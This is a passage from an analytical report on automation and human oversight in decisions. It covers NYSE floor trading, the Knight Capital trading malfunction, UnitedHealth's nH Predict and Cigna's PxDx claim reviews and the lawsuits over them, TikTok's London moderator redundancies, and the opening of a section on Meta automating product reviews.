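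Regulation was a factor as well as ownership. In 2005 the SEC adopted rules that protected a quoted price from being bypassed only if other traders could accept it immediately and automatically, which put a slow trading floor at a disadvantage. By the SEC's count, the New York exchange's share of trading in its listed companies fell from 79 per cent in January 2005 to 25 per cent in October 2009.

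Technical staff also had influence. *Automating Finance* (2019), by the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, follows the engineers of the London Stock Exchange, who began as support staff and gradually built the systems the market depended on. When the exchange put dealers' prices on screens in 1986, it expected its floor to stay in use, but dealers left it within months without being ordered to.

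### The New York floor in spring 2020

The New York Stock Exchange kept a smaller floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), it had about 2,000 floor brokers a few decades earlier and a few hundred just before the pandemic, when about 80 per cent of trading volume was already electronic. The exchange closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19. Designated market makers, the successors to the specialists, kept working remotely, but floor brokers could not trade. The closure therefore tested the value of floor brokers and face-to-face contact rather than that of market makers.

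Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared New York shares with similar ones on Nasdaq, an electronic exchange where nothing comparable had changed. This comparison was essential because share prices were swinging violently that month. Without the floor, New York shares had wider spreads (the gaps between buying and selling prices), and their prices strayed further from the shares' estimated underlying value. University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) puts the increase in these pricing errors at 2 to 6 per cent.

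According to the 2020 draft quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the damage was greatest around the opening and closing auctions, when the exchange gathers orders and sets a single price for each share. The floor later reopened in two stages under different conditions, and the researchers compared the stages to look for the cause. They concluded that people on the floor passed on useful information that algorithms lacked. Pricing errors rose by only a few per cent, but most trading was already electronic, so the remaining brokers evidently did something that software had not replaced.

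Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, were more critical of the closing auction. Ordinary traders had to enter their orders by 3.50 p.m., while floor brokers could add or change orders until ten seconds before 4 p.m. The exchange also left the brokers' orders out of its public forecasts of the closing price until 3.55 p.m. Before then, those forecasts missed the final price by more than 1 per cent on average, compared with 0.1 per cent on Nasdaq.

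While the floor was closed, the 3.55 forecast became about a third more accurate relative to Nasdaq's. The exchange had also matched 84 per cent of the final volume by that time, up from 56 per cent. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened in May.

The two studies partly disagree about the auctions, but they mostly measured different things. Ringgenberg and colleagues looked at the cost and accuracy of trading through the day, while Hu and Murphy looked at what outsiders could learn before the close. Brokers may well have supplied useful information while also profiting from rules that kept information from other traders. Hu and Murphy suggest that the closing privilege could be a partial subsidy to firms that must trade throughout the day.

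The exchange also had a financial reason to keep the brokers. Hu and Murphy estimate that fees on the brokers' special closing orders brought the exchange between $52 million and $101 million in extra revenue in 2018, which is a reason to treat its own research favouring the floor with some caution. An organization can keep people involved in decisions for the same kinds of reason that lead others to remove them, including income that has little to do with better decisions. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025) explains that floor brokers have used software to automate the entry of these orders since August 2025. The brokers have therefore kept their privilege even though much of the manual work is gone.

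### Knight Capital

Faster trading required a different kind of human control. Knight Capital, a large American broker, used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the summer of 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one, and no colleague checked. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the old code on that server should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but Knight had moved the function that tracked how much had been filled and never tested whether it still worked.

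On 1 August the server began sending orders without stopping. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) found that 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

People were supervising the system throughout, but they did not understand what they were seeing. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and according to the SEC nobody acted on them that day. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. On a trading floor, other people would have noticed a broker filling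 the same order thousands of times.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to control the risks of sending orders to an exchange, for instance by blocking orders that exceed a preset financial limit. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*). Among other things, the SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that would halt a malfunctioning system (WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). European rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

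Knight's router made roughly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Even an attentive supervisor would have needed time to find the cause of the fault, but a preset limit or a supervisor with a working off switch could have stopped the orders before anyone understood it.

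## Health insurance claims: UnitedHealth and Cigna

American health insurers have more time to review decisions than Knight Capital, whose software traded too quickly for anyone to approve each order. When an insurer denies coverage on medical grounds, a doctor normally has to sign the denial. Journalists reported that UnitedHealth and Cigna had kept these doctors but left their clinical staff little room for judgement. Both companies dispute this.

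### How an insurer approves a claim or a stay

An insurer can review care before it starts, while it continues, or afterwards, when a doctor or laboratory sends in a claim for payment. The reviewer checks whether the plan covers the service and whether the patient needs it, a requirement insurers call medical necessity.

After a hospital stay, an older patient may move to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or therapy. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, pays only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with Medicare's money, must cover the same services.

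UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how its subsidiary naviHealth reviews these stays. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, collects the patient's records and can approve more days. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a doctor on the company's staff, and only the medical director can refuse more days. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

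The law calls for a clinician's judgement because medical need depends on the patient. Someone with a broken hip who lives alone at the top of a staircase may need more care than someone with the same injury who lives with a healthy spouse. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that the companies processing Medicare claims could not use unauthorized blanket rules to deny coverage for it. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and some have since passed laws on insurers' use of AI.

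### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. A coordinator enters the diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and produces a likely length of stay and discharge date. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it gave 17 days.

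A company can use this prediction to plan a patient's return home without letting it determine how long the patient stays. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents suggesting that naviHealth went further after UnitedHealth bought it in 2020. In 2022 naviHealth told its care coordinators to keep their patients' total days within 3 per cent of the software's estimate. In 2023 the target was less than 1 per cent, so ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days between them. The 2023 figure included patients who left early for hospital or home, whom the 2022 document didn't mention, so the target may have tightened by less than it seems.

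A margin of 1 per cent is very narrow for one person's caseload. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but a patient with an estimate of 17 days typically leaves about eight days earlier or later. Over 100 such patients, chance alone would typically shift the average by 0.8 days, or nearly 5 per cent. A case manager who judged every patient perfectly would still exceed the target about four times in ten. These differences would largely cancel out across thousands of patients, and naviHealth said it based the target on company-wide data, but the target also appeared in a case manager's own performance goals.

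Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned anyone who repeatedly tried to extend stays, and sometimes asked whether they needed retraining. Supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed. In 2023, naviHealth fired one case manager, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. naviHealth said it never judged staff on that target alone.

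Sending a case to a doctor did not necessarily bring a fresh judgement. In 2021 staff complained that medical directors were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth later said it knew nothing of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read every document.

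Coordinators also lost some of their power to approve care. Until November 2023, they could not approve a nursing-facility stay for most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home. They had to send these requests to a medical director, who almost always refused, according to a current and a former employee. naviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its refusal rates. It said such cases were complicated enough to need a doctor. After what it called a standard review, it began letting coordinators approve these stays.

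Several former employees thought the software was useful and objected only to how managers used it. One said that after the purchase it changed from a tool for predicting how long a patient would stay into a target that staff had to meet. This suggests that managers' rules, rather than the software, took away the staff's discretion.

### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth Group told the court that its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. Coordinators use the tool to arrange help at home and to decide when to review a case, though they choose the final date. The company also said that since May 2023 coordinators had not used it to review admission requests. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

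One patient's records don't fit this account well. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified, and two days later her insurer refused further payment. A judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth. Her case shows that a doctor could see the estimate when reviewing a patient's coverage, but not how often this happened or whether the estimate determined the decision.

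The estimate could also matter even if doctors never saw it, because it could affect when they reviewed a case. According to former staff, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. If a patient's file reaches a doctor on day 17, payment can end that day, whereas a review a week later gives the patient another week to recover.

### Cigna's PxDx system

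Cigna used a simpler system for tests and treatments that patients had already had. The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), lists the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each procedure. If a claim pairs a blood test with a diagnosis not listed for that test, the computer marks the claim for refusal. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

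Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken more than seventy doctors working full time for those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

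Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who helped to create PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing and refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by simply paying for cheap tests. PxDx made it cheap to refuse those claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would stop payment on 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Cigna added the test, although staff had warned in their presentation of "a negative customer experience".

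Until then Cigna had paid for every one of these nerve tests without looking at the file, so PxDx didn't take the decision away from a doctor. Cigna replaced automatic payment with automatic refusal, and a refusal needed a doctor's signature. If ProPublica's sources are right, that signature was purely nominal oversight, since 1.2 seconds is not long enough to read a patient's name and diagnosis, let alone decide whether the patient is an exception.

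Cigna (2023) said that media reports had misrepresented PxDx, which it described as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. When ProPublica asked whether Cigna let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called the description "incorrect" but declined to elaborate. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, Cigna also said that most patients pay nothing extra even after a refusal, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx compares each claim with a fixed list of matching codes, so it is not AI in the sense of software that learns from data, but it does follow an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

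### The lawsuits in late 2026

Patients have sued both companies, and neither case has reached trial. Patients and the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether each refusal was medically wrong.

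In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records showing how it used nH Predict, how it rewarded and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and how much it had expected to save on care after a hospital stay by buying naviHealth. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The Senate finding does not separate the effect of the software from that of naviHealth's staff and rules.

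The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate is an allegation. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the complaint, which says that patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so their success rate is weak evidence about the other refusals. The low number of appeals doesn't show that those refusals were right, because many patients were too ill or too tired to fight.

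The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid because they did not get the human review they were promised. By August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against this argument, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

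The Cigna case, filed in California in July 2023, has narrowed too. Judge Dale Drozd let it go ahead in March 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he found the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to show a wrongful denial of benefits, and let them try again. He also held that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

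### Does handing over a decision reduce blame?

Refusing to pay for a sick person's care is unpopular, so an insurer could gain if patients blamed someone or something else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. In their laboratory game, one player could divide twenty points equally among four people, or take nine, give nine to a second player and leave one each for the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the two recipients could pay to take points away from the others. When the second player chose the unfair split, recipients mainly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated. Wanting to avoid punishment was a strong reason to delegate.

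In another laboratory experiment, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022). For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less angry when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced.

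*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, reports two survey experiments about court decisions, run on representative American samples. Unlike the punishment games, these experiments found no evidence that people blame a decision-maker less for a bad outcome when an algorithm recommended the same decision. This may be because the officials in the surveys took advice but still made the decision themselves, whereas the person who delegated in the punishment games gave the choice away. UnitedHealth says its doctors make the decisions, so the survey result may be the better guide to how people would judge those doctors.

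Delegation can also make people more willing to cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting it. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest. Setting a vague goal apparently let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat.

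naviHealth's target resembles that last condition in one respect. A manager who demands a variance of less than 1 per cent never has to tell anyone to cut off a particular patient. But naviHealth gave its goal to trained clinicians, who could object and did, while the machines in the main task simply carried out what people had set. Köbis and colleagues also found that, when people gave instructions in ordinary language, human agents were much less likely than AI models to carry out fully dishonest ones.

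### The moral crumple zone

The experiments on delegating to machines suggest a reason to remove people from decisions, but the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a reason to keep them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. She compared this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

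One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, then stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts of the crash emphasized the pilots' mistakes and understated the role of the automation, which had left them out of practice and then suddenly returned control to them.

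*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman, 2013) found something similar in an adaptation of Bartling and Fischbacher's game where the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. When a player delegated the choice, recipients punished that player less, and the intermediary more, than when the player chose an unfair split directly. A person can therefore absorb blame for an unfair result they had no power to prevent. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) examined how people assign blame for fatal accidents involving semi-automated cars. When only the human or only the machine had made an error, people mainly blamed whichever had made it. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less.

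If this is how blame works, an insurer worried about its reputation should keep a doctor's name on the refusal. Cigna's letters had one, and UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors decided. Lynch used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a medical director made the final decision. This doesn't prove that either company kept its doctors in order to blame them, because the law and the companies' own contracts required doctors anyway. The doctors also haven't received much of the blame so far. ProPublica named four of Cigna's doctors, but the patients in these two cases sued the companies, and most of the public anger has been at the companies and their software.

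### Cost, consistency and the evidence that could decide

Saving money explains most of what is known about both systems. Muney said that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". In a 2022 paper, Optum executives, including the one then in charge of naviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20 per cent per episode of care. UnitedHealth Group noted in its court filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. Nursing homes had for decades earned more by keeping patients longer than necessary, so there was waste to cut.

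But a saving for the insurer is an efficiency gain only if it frees resources. If a patient recovers just as well at home, a nurse and a bed are freed for others. If the family has to hire a carer, much of the cost has only moved to them. PxDx reviewed tests after laboratories had done them, so a refusal moved the bill to the patient or the provider. It saved resources only if doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests in future. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed for months after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. Cigna argued that he had no previous record of a deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer ruled that he had needed the test, and Cigna paid.

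Consistent medical criteria are also a respectable aim, because nursing homes, doctors and coordinators vary, and patients with the same needs should get the same care. A naviHealth training document told staff to ask a nursing home that resisted a discharge, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said this was meant to draw out evidence. The question would improve decisions if staff asked it to learn the answer, but when they have a target to meet, it puts the burden of proof on the patient.

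The best test of accuracy would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If they agreed with nearly all of them, the companies' account would be much stronger. If payment stopped on the predicted date even for patients who had since caught pneumonia, the refusals were based on the prediction rather than the patient's condition. Managers who only wanted consistency would have corrected staff who sent patients home too early as readily as those who let them stay too long. The discipline records that UnitedHealth has to produce could show whether they did.

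Evidence of blame shifting might be a message in which managers discussed how a doctor's signature, or a reference to the software, would protect them from complaints or lawsuits. The closest evidence so far is a former Cigna executive's recollection that his team thought PxDx might be in "a legal gray zone" and sent it to the company's lawyers, who approved it. That shows concern about the law, but not a wish to shift blame. The documents in the UnitedHealth case may reveal more about the company's motives than about the quality of nH Predict's predictions, because Elkins did not require the company to produce the software's data, rules or source code.

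## TikTok's London moderators and the union vote

On 22 August 2025, TikTok told several hundred moderators in London, who check videos for harmful content, that it planned to end that work there. They had been due to vote seven days later on whether a union should bargain for them. The union calls the plan union-busting. TikTok says it was reorganizing the work worldwide and that AI now does much of it. Unlike McCormick, who bought his moulding machines after strikers had beaten him, TikTok announced its cuts before its moderators had won union recognition.

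### How moderation works

A content moderator watches a video and decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that she saw pornography, terrorism, child abuse and self-harm (*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), a letter to British MPs, explains that AI systems first check everything users upload and pass possible violations to people. Ali Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, added in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026) that a video goes through the process again when its views pass certain thresholds. A person therefore reviews the doubtful videos that the software passes on, but reviews a video that the software removed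 by itself only if the user appeals.

Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them by automated detection. According to IT-Online, it removed 184 million in the first quarter, about 0.5 per cent of all uploads, which implies roughly 400 million uploads a day. A London moderator told Wootton-Cane (*Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*) that TikTok had at one point expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day. At that rate, the company would need more than 300,000 moderators working every day to watch each video once. Efficiency is reason enough to have software screen videos first, so the dispute is about who should judge the videos it passes on for review.

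People's share of removals fell sharply around the time the London moderators left. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* lists 175.3 million removals in the last quarter of 2025, of which 152.6 million, or 87 per cent, were automated. People made the other 22.7 million or so, but only 6 million in the next quarter. These figures support TikTok's claim that software was taking over the work. But the fall came months after TikTok announced the cuts, so the cuts may have partly caused it, if TikTok let software settle more cases because it had fewer moderators. TikTok reinstated just under 5 per cent of removed videos in both quarters, but that figure doesn't cover harmful videos that the software missed.

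Software also set the moderators' pace. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release from a non-profit supporting the moderators' legal case, describes a "utilisation rate" that penalized people who did not move the mouse or touch the screen within fixed time limits. Foxglove says moderators often had as little as six seconds to decide. Even at 1,200 videos in an eight-hour day, they would average only 24 seconds per video. Like tape time at General Electric, the utilisation rate measured whether people were busy rather than how well they decided.

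Foxglove says the moderators turned to a union after TikTok changed their working hours and sick pay. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) said they also wanted more say over how they kept the platform safe.

### From the union drive to the tribunal

In October 2024, the CWU already represented 200 TikTok workers, and hundreds in London were trying to form a union. That month, TikTok told at least 125 of its roughly 500 British safety staff that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). In an email to staff, TikTok said the cuts would let it use more "advanced technology" and work more closely with outside contractors.

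Foxglove says internal documents from May 2025 show that TikTok planned to keep human moderators in London until at least the end of the year, because some kinds of video needed human judgement. In June TikTok announced more than 500 new British jobs. It issued the redundancy notice on 22 August, a week before the planned union vote. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reports that about 400 moderators lost their jobs before Christmas, and that the CWU said it represented about 250 of them.

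In December two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter that gave it a month to respond. By 19 January 2026, lawyers had filed an employment tribunal claim for three former employees. *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (Cloete, 2026) reported on 2 February that four more, including Ouazar, had brought a second claim. In November 2026 Elton still described the dismissed workers as fighting back, and by early December no ruling had been reported in either case.

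TikTok calls the claims "baseless" and says the cuts were part of a "wider global reorganisation" made possible by better technology. It also says AI tools had reduced moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76 per cent in a year. In November 2025 Law wrote to the MPs that the company's evidence suggested the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that the committee replied that TikTok had shared neither the data nor the risk assessment behind this claim. TikTok responded that it publishes moderation statistics every quarter. Those statistics cover the videos it removed, but the MPs wanted to know how losing the moderators would affect users.

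### What the timing and the documents suggest

The moderators' most striking evidence is that the notice came a week before the planned vote. TikTok might have wanted to act before the vote because an employer planning redundancies on this scale in Britain must consult the recognized union or, if there is none, representatives elected by the staff. A company that had already decided to close the department could therefore avoid dealing with the union by announcing the closure first. In that case, the vote would explain when TikTok announced the closure but not why it decided to close the department.

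Job cuts and organizing can also coincide because the cuts cause the organizing. After the 2024 round, one moderator told the Bureau, "I'm afraid there's more to come". The TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, an open letter from October 2025, says the moderators wanted a union partly for job security. People who expect redundancies have a good reason to hurry a union vote, which makes the vote more likely to fall close to a redundancy notice.

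The timeline in the May documents is weak evidence that TikTok suddenly changed its plans. The moderators left shortly before Christmas, so TikTok kept people moderating in London for roughly as long as Foxglove says the documents planned. The documents' reason for keeping people is more damaging to the company, because if some videos needed human judgement in May, it is hard to see how AI alone could have replaced everyone by December.

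The June announcement is even weaker evidence. Stella Caram, Foxglove's head of legal, said that TikTok had promised to hire hundreds more moderators. In the sentence Foxglove quotes, TikTok promised more than 500 British jobs but didn't specify what kind. It could have meant to hire engineers and sales staff while closing its moderation team, although the executive who welcomed the growth also ran trust and safety, and linked the growth to a "deep commitment to safety".

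The public knows of the May documents only through Foxglove, which had an incentive to choose the passages that best supported its case. Nobody has published a message in which a TikTok manager connects the cuts to the vote.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Much of the work still done by people would move to other workers. In the letter, Law credited the expected improvement to "AI, third parties and specialist teams", and TikTok said it would concentrate the work in fewer sites around the world. Wootton-Cane saw screenshots of job advertisements for moderators in Morocco, posted on TikTok's internal platform after the London announcement. TikTok said only that it had safety roles in a variety of locations.

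Cost is an obvious reason for such a move. According to the Bureau, moderators in Britain earned about £2,000 a month in 2022, while some who worked for a TikTok contractor in Colombia earned £235, less than an eighth as much. With that pay gap, TikTok could save money by moving the work even if its AI had not improved. According to the TUC letter, there was "no proper business case" because TikTok's revenue in Britain and Europe had risen by 40 per cent, but a growing company can still want to cut costs.

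Relocation therefore weakens both public explanations. TikTok's emphasis on technology leaves out the relocation. The union's account is not the only plausible one, because TikTok would have a commercial motive to move the work whether or not its London moderators organized. That motive is not quite efficiency either, since the saving comes from lower pay.

Moving work to contractors can also weaken moderators' bargaining position, whatever TikTok intended. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025) reports that moderators in Turkey who checked TikTok videos for the contractor Telus Digital are suing it, and that they say it fired them for trying to unionize. Telus made those decisions, so they are poor evidence of TikTok's motives. But if the moderators are right, a contractor's staff may find it no easier to organize than TikTok's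 did.

### The analysts who checked other moderators

TikTok cut both union members and non-members when it closed most of its London moderation team, so the first claim depends heavily on timing. The second claim concerns a smaller team, from which TikTok chose whom to keep. According to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*, the four claimants were content quality analysts, whose main job was to check and train moderators at contractors overseas. TikTok was therefore already sending moderation abroad before the August announcement. The planned union vote would not have covered the analysts, but they had supported it openly, with union merchandise in the office and union banners on their profile pictures.

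In September 2025, TikTok told the analysts to apply for jobs in a new "AI Data Operations" team. Foxglove says the work was almost identical to their existing work and that every union member who applied was rejected. The eleven people left without a post were all union members.

If this is accurate, chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose ten members and ten non-members had applied for ten posts and TikTok had chosen among them at random. All ten posts would have gone to non-members about once in 185,000 draws. With only three members among thirteen applicants, this would happen about once in 286 draws. Foxglove does not say how many people applied, and TikTok may have had other grounds for its choices, such as performance scores. Ouazar says she was a top performer and that managers began to criticize her only after she became active in the union. TikTok's selection records could provide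 a direct test, so this claim is potentially stronger than the first, even though it involves far fewer people.

### Berlin, Dublin and other offices

TikTok made similar cuts in places where no vote was imminent. Around the time of the 2024 London announcement, about 500 staff in Malaysia, most of them moderators, also learned they were losing their jobs. In Berlin, TikTok planned to cut 150 safety jobs and 15 livestreaming jobs, out of a workforce of 400, and give the work to AI or outside contractors. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's record of large job cuts, gives greater efficiency as the company's aim.

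TikTok's Berlin staff stopped work for a day on 23 July 2025 to protest the planned cuts, as Desmarais (2025) reported, and held another warning strike in September. Their slogan was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" The European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* reports that TikTok refused to bargain collectively with their union, ver.di. That refusal suggests TikTok did not want to negotiate with a union over the cuts, but it cannot explain why the company decided to make them, because that decision came first.

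*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) lists earlier job cuts, including 300 in the Netherlands and others in Asia and Africa. On 1 July 2026, TikTok announced that it would cut 667 jobs in Ireland, about 40 per cent of its staff there, mainly in trust and safety. It also planned to create 320 jobs, for a net loss of about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). TikTok announced another round of lay-offs that September.

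This pattern is good evidence that the global reorganization was real and that TikTok did not invent it to defeat a vote in London. The vote could still have affected the timing of the London cuts or how many of the team kept their jobs. Dublin's large cuts came almost a year later. That gap could reflect a penalty for organizing in London, but TikTok had other reasons to keep its Dublin safety staff longer, because Dublin is its European headquarters and they set policy for much of the world. A better comparison would be an office with similar pay and work but no union drive. If TikTok had planned to keep its moderators there while closing London, the union's case would be much stronger.

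### What a tribunal could decide

The first claim alleges unlawful detriment and automatically unfair dismissal. Vibe 107.6's *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts* defines unlawful detriment as treating workers unfairly because they used a protected employment right. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was union membership or activity. The moderators' lawyers object separately to the redundancy notices and the dismissals, so a tribunal might find that TikTok had a genuine reason to close the team but timed the notices to disrupt the vote.

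To decide this, the tribunal could require documents and question managers under oath. The most useful evidence would be the date when London was first listed for closure, and whether the people who chose 22 August knew about the vote. If the plan to close London predated the union drive, the first claim would be badly weakened. TikTok's defence would be weakened about as much if managers had planned to keep the team and dropped that plan when they learned of the vote.

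A ruling for either side would not show how well AI moderates, because an employer can honestly believe in a technology that turns out to be worse. The tribunal also would not decide why TikTok cut jobs in Berlin or Dublin. The moderators want their jobs back as well as compensation, but a British employer can refuse an order to reinstate someone and pay more compensation instead. If the two sides settle, the planning documents could stay private.

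## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with AI

In 2025 and 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave AI much of the work that people had done in checking whether new products might harm users and in moderating posts, adverts and accounts. Another plan, Project OT, would have shrunk many of the company's other teams. Reporters have obtained internal Meta documents about the product checks and Project OT, but most of the evidence on moderation comes from Meta's statements and from employees who spoke to newspapers.

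### Reviews of new products

Human reviewers at Meta used to check whether a new feature might expose private data, harm children or spread falsehoods, and the product team could not launch it until they approved. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews.

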